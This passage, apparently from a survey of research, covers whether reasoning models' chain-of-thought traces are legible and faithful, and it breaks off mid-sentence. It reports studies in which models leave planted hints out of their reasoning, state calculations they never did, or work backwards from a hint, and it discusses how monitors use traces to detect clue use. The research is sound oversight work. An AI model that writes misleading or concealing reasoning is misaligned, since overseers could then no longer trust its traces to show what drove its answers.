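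Both findings can be true because the cutting experiment compares finished traces with interrupted ones, while the correlation compares legible traces with illegible ones. Suppose QwQ answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time when it finishes its reasoning, whether in clear English or garbled text, and 35 per cent of the time when someone stops it halfway. Cutting the trace would then halve accuracy, even though legibility and accuracy are uncorrelated. The garbled text could therefore help the model reach the right answer, but no more than English would.

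The illegible text could also contribute nothing to the answer. As one reader objected in the discussion of Jose's study, the cut removes everything after the first illegible passage, including any clear reasoning that comes later. Jose got similar results with pieces of 500 characters, but this does not answer the objection, because he still discarded the rest of the trace.

In the same discussion, *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports that QwQ, when given complete traces to answer from, did better with the more illegible ones. The advantage disappeared after controlling for trace length.

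### The same model on another host

Jose's figures for R1 depended on which company was running the model. DeepSeek-AI published R1's weights, so many companies offer it, and some configure it badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) reran Jose's code using a different host, on 100 questions with three samples each.

| R1 on GPQA Diamond | Jose's host | Second host |
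|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. No trace from the second host scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported 29.4 per cent above 7. Answers improved most on the questions that had produced the worst traces, with incorrect answers falling from 78 to 48 per cent. The second host got better answers from what should be the same weights, so the first was probably running the model incorrectly.

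Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He still finds the truncation results interesting and thinks QwQ is probably less sensitive to the choice of host, though he is not confident.

Emmons and colleagues had also found R1 easy to read. It scored above 99 per cent for legibility on their difficult tasks, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B.

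The comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces gibberish. R1-Zero is better evidence, because DeepSeek-AI itself reported that the model's output was hard to read, so an outside host cannot be the cause. R1's legibility is little evidence of what outcome rewards do alone, because its developers also trained it on readable examples and rewarded consistent language.

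### Attempts to produce illegible reasoning

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), a project from the research mentoring programme SPAR, varied the training settings directly. It used GRPO to train two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on Big-Math, a larger dataset with harder problems. To save computing power, it trained only a small set of added weights.

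Sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, had the clearest effect. At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities. At 1.5, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes only 100 times less likely. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, these small probabilities add up.

At 1.5, with an extra reward for unpredictable text, the smaller model wrote more and more nonsense as it trained on GSM8K, while its accuracy held steady or rose. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, it wrote little or no nonsense.

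The model still wrote out its reasoning amid the nonsense. On a problem about saving for an $800 phone, it subtracted the $240 trade-in, divided the remaining $560 by weekly earnings of $80, and got 7 weeks. It wrote each step in English, with fragments of code, Thai and Korean in between. The model seemed to have learned to ignore these fragments. After longer training on Big-Math at a temperature of 1.5, some nonsense appeared even in samples taken at a temperature of 1.

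The project also varied the coefficient of the drift penalty between −0.1 and 0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the model for moving away from its reference model. Models trained this way often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation, which is an easy way to drift without risking the answer. At a low temperature of 0.3, their output often stayed fully legible despite the reward for drifting.

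The project set length budgets to try to force the 7-billion-parameter model to compress its reasoning. In a short run that mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model wrote about 270 tokens when told to use 10, and got 86.5 per cent of those problems right, against 88.8 per cent with the 500-token budget. In a longer run with a budget of 50, it learned to write exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When the project instead lowered the budget gradually, traces shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent, but the text stayed generally legible. None of these runs produced a compact private notation that worked.

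A reader of the SPAR report described a different outcome. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events and penalised traces outside a set range of lengths. With a range of 800 to 1,200 tokens the language became strange, and with a target of about 1,600 it became gibberish. His models were shortening their traces because the task was too hard to reason about productively, so the penalty may have forced them to write filler. He had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote.

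The SPAR models started training with readable traces learned from R1 and could already solve many of the problems, so they had little need for new ways of reasoning. Their results may not carry over to a large model learning to do something it could not do before.

### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller argue that unfamiliar tasks are what cause the language to drift. They define language drift as the divergence between what people would write and what the model writes, averaged over prompts *x*:

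$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This quantity grows as the model π becomes less likely to produce text that people would write. The paper proves that training on outcome rewards alone sets no upper limit on it, since a model can make human-like traces arbitrarily improbable without losing reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does set a limit, because the model has to keep those examples probable. The proof leaves out the drift penalty and shows only that drift can happen.

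Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as traces, so drift can rise while the traces stay readable. Suppose people get a question wrong 10 per cent of the time. A model that reduces its errors from one in a thousand to one in a million raises its drift from 0.37 to 1.06, counting the answers alone, even if every trace is easy to read. They acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but still count it as drift because the same trace now leads to different answers.

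Their experiment compared RLVR with fine-tuning on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, using small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with five runs per method. To measure legibility, they gave three other small models part of a trace, without the question, and asked them to guess the original model's answer. This tests sufficiency, which is whether a reader can reach the model's answer from the trace alone.

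Before training, Qwen often gave the right answer but then kept writing new questions, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma solved very few problems before training. For those two, readers recovered the answer less often from RLVR traces than from fine-tuned ones, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, readers recovered it almost equally often from both.

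Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs were also worse at reading one another's traces than their fine-tuned counterparts were. The traces seem to have drifted in a different direction in each run, which would make it harder to use one model to interpret another.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. Qwen differs from the other two models in more than its familiarity with the task, and it is the only model of its kind in the comparison. The fine-tuned models had also learned from human solutions, so the difference in legibility between them and the RLVR models reflects the effects of both imitation and RLVR. A reader may also fail to follow a trace for reasons other than odd language. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. Sullivan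 and Koller say that the drift in their models never became as severe as in some frontier models.

### Shorthand, residue or artefact

Illegible text could be a private shorthand that carries information the model needs. It could be residue, meaning useless text that remains because training never penalised it. Or it could be a sampling artefact caused by a high temperature or a faulty host. Two tests should give different results depending on which explanation is correct.

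| Explanation | Run the same weights on a sound host at an ordinary temperature | Delete the illegible text and fine-tune the model on the edited traces |
|---|---|---|
| Private shorthand | Illegible text remains | Accuracy falls |
| Residue | Illegible text remains | Accuracy holds |
| Artefact of sampling | Illegible text mostly disappears | Accuracy holds |

The fine-tuning in the last column matters because a model can do worse without text it is used to, even if that text is useless. Caleb Biddulph, who proposed the test in the discussion of Jose's study, had seen the accuracy of a model that judged loan applications fall from 99.5 to 81.3 per cent when he made it answer immediately, though he believed that its reasoning didn't help it judge them. Jose's truncation experiment did not include this kind of fine-tuning.

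Biddulph also suggested replacing the illegible tokens with dots instead of deleting them, in case the extra computation helps the model regardless of what the tokens mean. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that irrelevant filler improved some models' accuracy on synthetic tasks, though reinforcement learning did not produce a lasting benefit of this kind.

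Another participant thought there was a 90 per cent chance that deletion followed by fine-tuning would reduce the performance of the models in Jose's study by no more than 3 per cent. Jose expected a larger loss for models whose traces are at least as illegible as those of OpenAI's o3. He had wanted to run the test but never got round to it.

On present evidence, much of R1's gibberish was an artefact, and the nonsense in the SPAR runs was residue. But an artefact can become residue. High temperature adds random tokens to outputs that happen to be right, and GRPO then reinforces those tokens along with everything else, which would explain why some persisted at a temperature of 1. A reader of the SPAR report expected that a model would then gradually start to use its own gibberish. None of the experiments here has shown this, though none trained a large model for long on problems that were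 new to it.

### Newer models and hidden traces

o3's reasoning traces are the best candidate for a real shorthand. Participants in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cite figures showing that on GPQA questions o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times more often than the word appears in ordinary web text. The traces also contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

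Bronson Schoen, who helped publish the o3 traces, argues that their strange language had two causes. The model already used words in new senses before safety training, but it did not repeat them endlessly. The repetition seems to have come from safety training, which acted directly on the trace. If he is right, outcome rewards produced the shift in meaning but not the most conspicuous gibberish.

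Schoen expects such shifts unless developers act to prevent them. nostalgebraist disagrees, pointing out that models from many other companies write much more readable traces than o3 did, even before its safety training, and that some of them probably received more reinforcement learning. Schoen answers that those companies may have trained their models' traces to be readable without announcing it. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it rewarded traces directly in models before Claude 4.5, and that later models began by learning from the earlier models' traces. Claude's good result in Jose's study is therefore poor evidence about the effect of an outcome reward alone.

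Readability has not improved steadily in OpenAI's later models. Participants in the same discussion quote measurements by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research from the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. About 0.55 per cent of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the model got stuck in repetitive loops. This looks more like R1-Zero's language mixing than a code, but someone who reads only English would miss some of the content.

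Outsiders can rarely check such figures. Many developers show users only a summary of the trace, which can be readable even when the trace is not. Outside researchers mostly depend on the excerpts and statistics that developers and their chosen evaluators publish. Open models can be inspected directly, but *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that the kind of illegibility found in OpenAI's models was hard to reproduce in them. To separate the effect of the outcome reward from that of later training, a developer would have to publish raw traces from successive stages of one training run and state which stages, if any, trained the traces directly.

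## How can faithful reasoning be told from plausible reasoning?

A plausible trace may not be faithful, because it can be written in clear English and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model that makes a decision and a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, that explains it. The component learns what good explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties its text to how the model decided.

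Researchers often fail to distinguish faithful reasoning from plausible reasoning. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), though these samples are small.

Since readers' ratings measure only plausibility, researchers need another test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out comparing explanations with correct solutions, because an explanation of a wrong output can also be faithful. A better approach is to change something and watch what the model does. For example, if certain input words are decisive according to an explanation, deleting them should change the output. Because faithfulness comes in degrees, Jacovi and Goldberg think it is more useful to measure how faithful explanations are for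 a given model, task or kind of input than to look for single counterexamples.

### Shoppers and stockings

People also give plausible reasons that leave out the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

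In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorizing the pairs raised how often students gave the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

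Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying a general theory of what causes such choices, not by observing their own thinking. In support, they note that people who had only read about an experiment made predictions very similar to what the participants reported. Such a theory is sometimes right, so people can explain themselves accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

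The shoppers also explained their choices after making them, whereas a model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can affect the answer. The shoppers are therefore most like a model explaining how it reached an answer it has already given.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can plant a cause in a model's prompt, much as Nisbett and Wilson planted word pairs, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by comparing similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, which affected the answers but never appeared in the reasoning.

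Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 per cent of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent.

To see how the scoring works, suppose the baker's problem is multiple choice, with options A (3 bags), B (5), C (8) and D (18). The model correctly answers A. The researcher then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.

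| Answer with the hint | Trace | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any | Not counted, because the answer did not change |
| C or D | Any | Not counted, because this is not the hinted answer |
| B | "The professor says B, so I'll go with 5." | 1 |
| B | "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. She sells 30, in bags of 6. 30 ÷ 6 = 5." | 0 |

The disclosure rate is the average score over the cases that count:

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the trace attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

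If a hint changes the model's answer to 40 of 100 questions, and the reasoning traces for 10 of those 40 acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. The other 60 questions do not affect the rate, so it does not measure how easily hints sway the model.

The last trace in the table has the same wording as the earlier faithful trace in which the model misread the problem, so a reader can't tell from it that a hint changed the answer.

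The scoring rule treats every switch as caused by the hint. Suppose 25 answers switch, but 5 would have switched on a second attempt without the hint. The hint did not influence those five, so their traces have nothing to acknowledge, and the rate could not exceed 80 per cent even if every other trace acknowledged the hint. Young reduced this problem by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, though any added text can still change a close decision.

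### Hint results on newer models

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, as classified by Claude Sonnet 4. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

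How often the traces acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 per cent for hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, 77.7 per cent for those about the grading system, 53.9 per cent for those from a professor, and 35.5 per cent for those presented as the model's own previous answer. The models were least likely to disclose deference to an expert or to their own supposed past answers, and both influences could easily arise in ordinary conversations.

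DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment. The difference is a reason not to treat either figure as a fixed property of R1.

The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on the method of judging. Young also used a two-stage procedure that searched each trace for phrases suggesting acknowledgment, then sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. When the hint came from a professor, this procedure found acknowledgment in 97.3 per cent of cases, compared with 53.9 per cent for the single judge. A trace could pass the phrase search by mentioning the professor, but the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The panel could also have missed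 acknowledgments because it received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, and one model's median trace was several times longer, at 3,818 tokens.

In Young's keyword counts, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognized. But final answers usually leave out most of the trace, so a preference for short answers could also produce a gap.

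All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so his results may not apply to helpful hints. He cites Cornish and Rogers, who found in a study of 445 logic puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

A low disclosure rate is good evidence that traces omit factors that change answers. A high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it covers only the influence the researcher planted, and a trace can mention that influence while misdescribing everything else.

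### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Researchers can also test whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces for each question, truncated each trace after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from the part that remained. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the full trace, the later sentences probably did not decide it.

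*LIFT* (2025) expresses a version of this test as a formula. Let *q* be the question, *a* the answer, and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the steps of the trace. The score for step *i* is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the researcher removes that step and everything after it:

$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.9 after the full trace about the baker, but only 0.3 if the trace stops before the division. The division step scores log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability were already 0.9 before the division, the score would be zero.

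Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into traces. In one question, 30 per cent of a fictional people owned a television, and 24 per cent of these owners had at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2 per cent. Another model then changed 24 to 20 in one sentence of the trace. Continuing from there, the first model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The changed answer shows that the model was using the trace.

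The table gives results for four of the eight sets. In the last two columns, zero means the intervention never changed the answer, and higher numbers mean the model depended more on its trace.

| Questions | Correct without trace | Correct with trace | Dependence, cutting | Dependence, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
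| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Giving the model its full reasoning trace instead of none changed more than 60 per cent of its answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10 per cent on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, the model depended heavily on its traces but gained only about one percentage point in accuracy, so a trace can affect an answer without improving it.

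A model that can answer nearly every question without a trace has little need for one, so these scores partly reflect how easy the questions are for the model, which complicates comparisons between models. Lanham and colleagues described the reasoning of larger, more capable models as less faithful because they found that these models depended less on their traces on most tasks. The title of a later replication, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggests instead that the larger models simply needed the traces less.

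Two further tests checked whether the trace helped the model in hidden ways. Replacing the trace with dots gave the model the same room for extra computation but did not improve its accuracy, although Baherwani and colleagues later found that filler did help some models on synthetic tasks. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in the exact wording.

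As Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, a trace is not necessarily faithful just because the model's answer depends on it. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models benefited from writing search records that were unrelated to the maze they were solving. A trace can also be faithful when the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, a model might work out the baker's answer in a single pass, using the same multiplication, subtraction and division that it then writes down. The trace would then be accurate, even though cutting it would not change the answer.

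### When the tests disagree

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied both kinds of test to the same traces. They gave hints to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the models switched their answers, at least 80 per cent of the traces did not acknowledge the hint. But when the researchers replaced these traces with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one. Many traces that failed the hint test therefore still affected the answer.

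In the baker's problem, for example, the professor's opinion may have led the model to misread which rolls go into bags, and the misreading may then have led it to 5. If so, the trace leaves out the professor but accurately reports the rest. Zaman and Srivastava looked for this kind of indirect influence using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that does not. They found that some of a hint's influence can pass through a trace that never mentions the hint.

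Some researchers call a reasoning trace incomplete rather than unfaithful when it omits a detail that changed the answer. They argue that any account in words must leave out much of what a network computes. This is a fair objection to the label "unfaithful", but it is less reassuring to someone who relies on the trace to learn what changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. They reasoned that if a model leaves out the hint only because it is selecting what to write, some of its other traces should mention it. With hints from a professor, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of acknowledging the hint in at least one of 16 traces, while the two Llama models stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint came from metadata or visual marks, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance for any model.

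Even the Gemma result could occur if a typical trace was uninformative. If each trace had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. But a user normally sees only one trace, which would leave out the hint 87 per cent of the time.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to observe the model's computation directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts.

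Anthropic's researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

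The model gave the usual explanation after the fact, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, so the example does not show that reasoning written before an answer is unfaithful. Two other cases from the same research test such reasoning more directly. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps were faithful, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

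The researchers also changed an intermediate step inside the network. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than finding the Texas features alone, because it shows that the answer depended on them.

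These methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model could have calculated the cosine in a part the researchers could not see. The researchers also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, which made long reasoning traces impractical to analyze.

### Hints that need working out

The main objection to the hint experiments is that their hints are too easy to use. A model can read that the answer is B and choose B without writing anything down, so omitting the hint takes no effort. The experiments therefore don't show that a model could leave out reasoning it can complete only by writing it down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, examines whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor a model even when the traces are incomplete.

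METR gave models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so guessing was impractical and a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required several steps. One was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and a remark that adding 4 to the puzzle's solution gave the answer to the mathematics problem.

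METR measured a clue's difficulty by estimating how much probability the model gave the clued answer when it had to respond without a reasoning trace. Three clues taken from Anthropic's experiments scored at least 99 per cent for every model. The models could not use the hardest clues, which scored 1 per cent or less, without writing out their reasoning.

METR also scored traces by two standards. Under strict faithfulness, the model had to acknowledge the clue in its trace. Under relaxed faithfulness, it could instead write out every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, given the clue "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This trace fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

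Among 21,272 outputs that used clues too hard to solve without a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. The models did not reliably meet the strict standard, even on complex clues. The experiment is therefore evidence that necessary calculations appear in the trace, but not that the trace correctly reports where they came from.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problems, traces and answers without the clues, and asked it to detect when a model had used one. It caught 99.3 per cent of the cases and correctly classified 96.2 per cent of the outputs produced without a clue. The detection rate was about 99 per cent even for the easiest clues. However, if only 1 output in 100 used a clue, there would be nearly four false alarms for every correct detection.

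The problems probably also made detection easier, because when a model answers a problem it cannot solve, a missing or unconvincing derivation is a sign that it used a clue. If a professor's wrong opinion sways the model on an easier question, there may be no such sign, because the model can write a believable argument for the wrong option. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time.

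Young's 2026 experiments do not test METR's point on newer models, because his text hints state the answer outright. Whether a clue is easy or hard also depends on the model. A model that can solve the pasta puzzle without writing out the steps would not need to include them in its trace.

### Faithful but wrong, valid but unfaithful

None of these tests measures whether the reasoning is correct. In the corruption test, the model followed the mistake about televisions to a wrong answer, which showed that it depended on its trace. If it had ignored the altered sentence and still chosen 7.2 per cent, it would have been right, but this would have counted as evidence that the trace did not matter.

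The explanation in the addition example, by contrast, is valid but unfaithful. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but Claude did not add them that way. Nwadike and colleagues propose evaluating both validity and faithfulness instead of relying on the accuracy of the final answer.

Whether plausibility or faithfulness matters more depends on what the reader wants to know. Anyone who checks the carrying method can be sure the answer is 95, however Claude reached it. But someone who believes Claude used this method would expect its mistakes on other sums to come from forgotten carries, when they might come from a poor estimate of the sum's size.

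## Does training on verifiable rewards make reasoning more faithful?

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a finished model. Measuring RLVR's effect requires running the same tests before and after training, or at several points during it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using two measures. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, and sufficiency is whether a reader can reach the answer from the trace alone.

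### Causal importance

Yu and colleagues cut the trace short, as Lanham and colleagues did, but after every token instead of every sentence. After each cut they make the model answer immediately and record the probability of the answer it gave originally. If *p*ₖ is that probability after *k* tokens and *p*_T is the probability after the full trace of *T* tokens, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between them:

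$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution describes an event with two outcomes, which here are giving the original answer and giving any other. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For two probabilities *p* and *q* it works out as

$$\mathrm{JS}=h\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big(h(p)+h(q)\big),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

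With logarithms to base 2, as here, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

Suppose two models write the same four steps for the problem about the baker's rolls, but one needs the steps to reach the answer and the other has memorized it. The table uses invented probabilities. It cuts the trace after each step instead of each token to keep the arithmetic short.

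| Trace up to this step | Probability of "3", model that needs the steps | Divergence from the end | Probability of "3", model that remembers | Divergence from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 4 trays of 12 rolls." | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| "4 × 12 = 48." | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| "48 − 30 = 18." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "18 ÷ 6 = 3." | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Average (CIR)** | | **0.31** | | **0.001** |

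The score also depends on where in the trace the answer becomes likely. Suppose the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first tenth of a long trace, and the model spends the rest checking its work. The score is then only about 0.05, even though the model could not have answered without that first tenth. When the trace is short, a low score is therefore better evidence that the model did not use it.

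### Sufficiency

To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues first delete the answer from the trace. They then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the trace to an answer, once with the question in front of it and once without. The trace passes if the two attempts agree:

$$\mathrm{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\,a_{\text{with}}=a_{\text{without}}\,\big]$$

SR stands for sufficiency of reasoning, and the two *a*'s are the answers that GPT-4o-mini reaches with and without the question. The bold 1 means the score is 1 if these answers match and 0 if they differ.

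The two models in the table wrote the same text, so they get the same sufficiency score. That score is 1, because the trace still ends in "18 ÷ 6" after the deletion and a reader gets 3 with or without the question. The trace from the model that remembered the answer is therefore sufficient, even though it has almost no causal importance.

Suppose a model writes, "First count the rolls. Then take away the ones she sold. Then divide by the size of a bag. That gives the number of bags." A reader with the question can follow this plan and get 3, but a reader without the question has no numbers to work with, so the score is 0.

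Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can pass while leaving out steps that the reader fills in. The formula also compares the reader's two answers only with each other, so a trace that led to the same wrong answer twice would pass. But the test is strict in one way, since a trace can fail just for not repeating the numbers in the question, which users normally have in front of them.

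### Forty kinds of puzzle

Yu and colleagues took 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check. The tasks included geometry problems, ciphers, small sudokus and instructions for rearranging a grid of numbers. For each task, they used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 examples, with traces of up to 1,024 tokens.

Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. A developer therefore cannot infer from better answers that the traces have improved too. However, the experiment does not show that RLVR generally makes traces worse, since each measure rose or held steady on more than half the tasks.

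Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all the tasks, improvements in accuracy tended to go with improvements in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57), but their correlation with improvements in causal importance was only 0.17, which could be due to chance. Tasks with high scores on these measures before training tended to have high scores afterwards, especially for sufficiency.

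On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met. On the grid task, its accuracy rose while its traces shrank until they just restated the instructions. In the most extreme case, a Llama model of similar size was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its trace read "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its prompt.

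Yu and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to solve many of these puzzles without using the trace. To check, they trained the 3-billion-parameter model again with a prompt that asked for only the answer. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning scored about 5 percentage points lower than the one that answered directly, while on the other tasks it scored 18 points higher.

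This is good evidence that the trace contributed little to learning in the first group. GRPO reinforces whatever text comes before a right answer, so the reward would not have preserved the content of these traces once the model could answer without it.

The result comes from small models and synthetic puzzles, many of which a network can apparently learn to solve in a single pass. Models may be less able to do this on harder problems. When Yu and colleagues applied the same training to the hardest level of MATH problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11 to 56 per cent. Sufficiency also generally rose in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although causal importance stayed close to zero on some tasks. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both measures ended low on most tasks.

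Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is right. One of the paper's examples of an improved trace, from the MATH run, finds the area between the graphs of |*x*| and 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. The trace gives concrete steps and reaches the right answer, but it describes the wrong shape, a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) that happens to have the same area.

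Yu and colleagues could raise both scores by fine-tuning on some expert traces before RLVR or by adding the scores to the reward, so training on outcomes does not have to result in low scores.

### Early gains in monitorability

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report a more encouraging finding in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They measured monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the overseer can read. In their test, a second language model read the trace and predicted whether a planted hint had led the first model to its answer.

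They scored it with a formula from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues:

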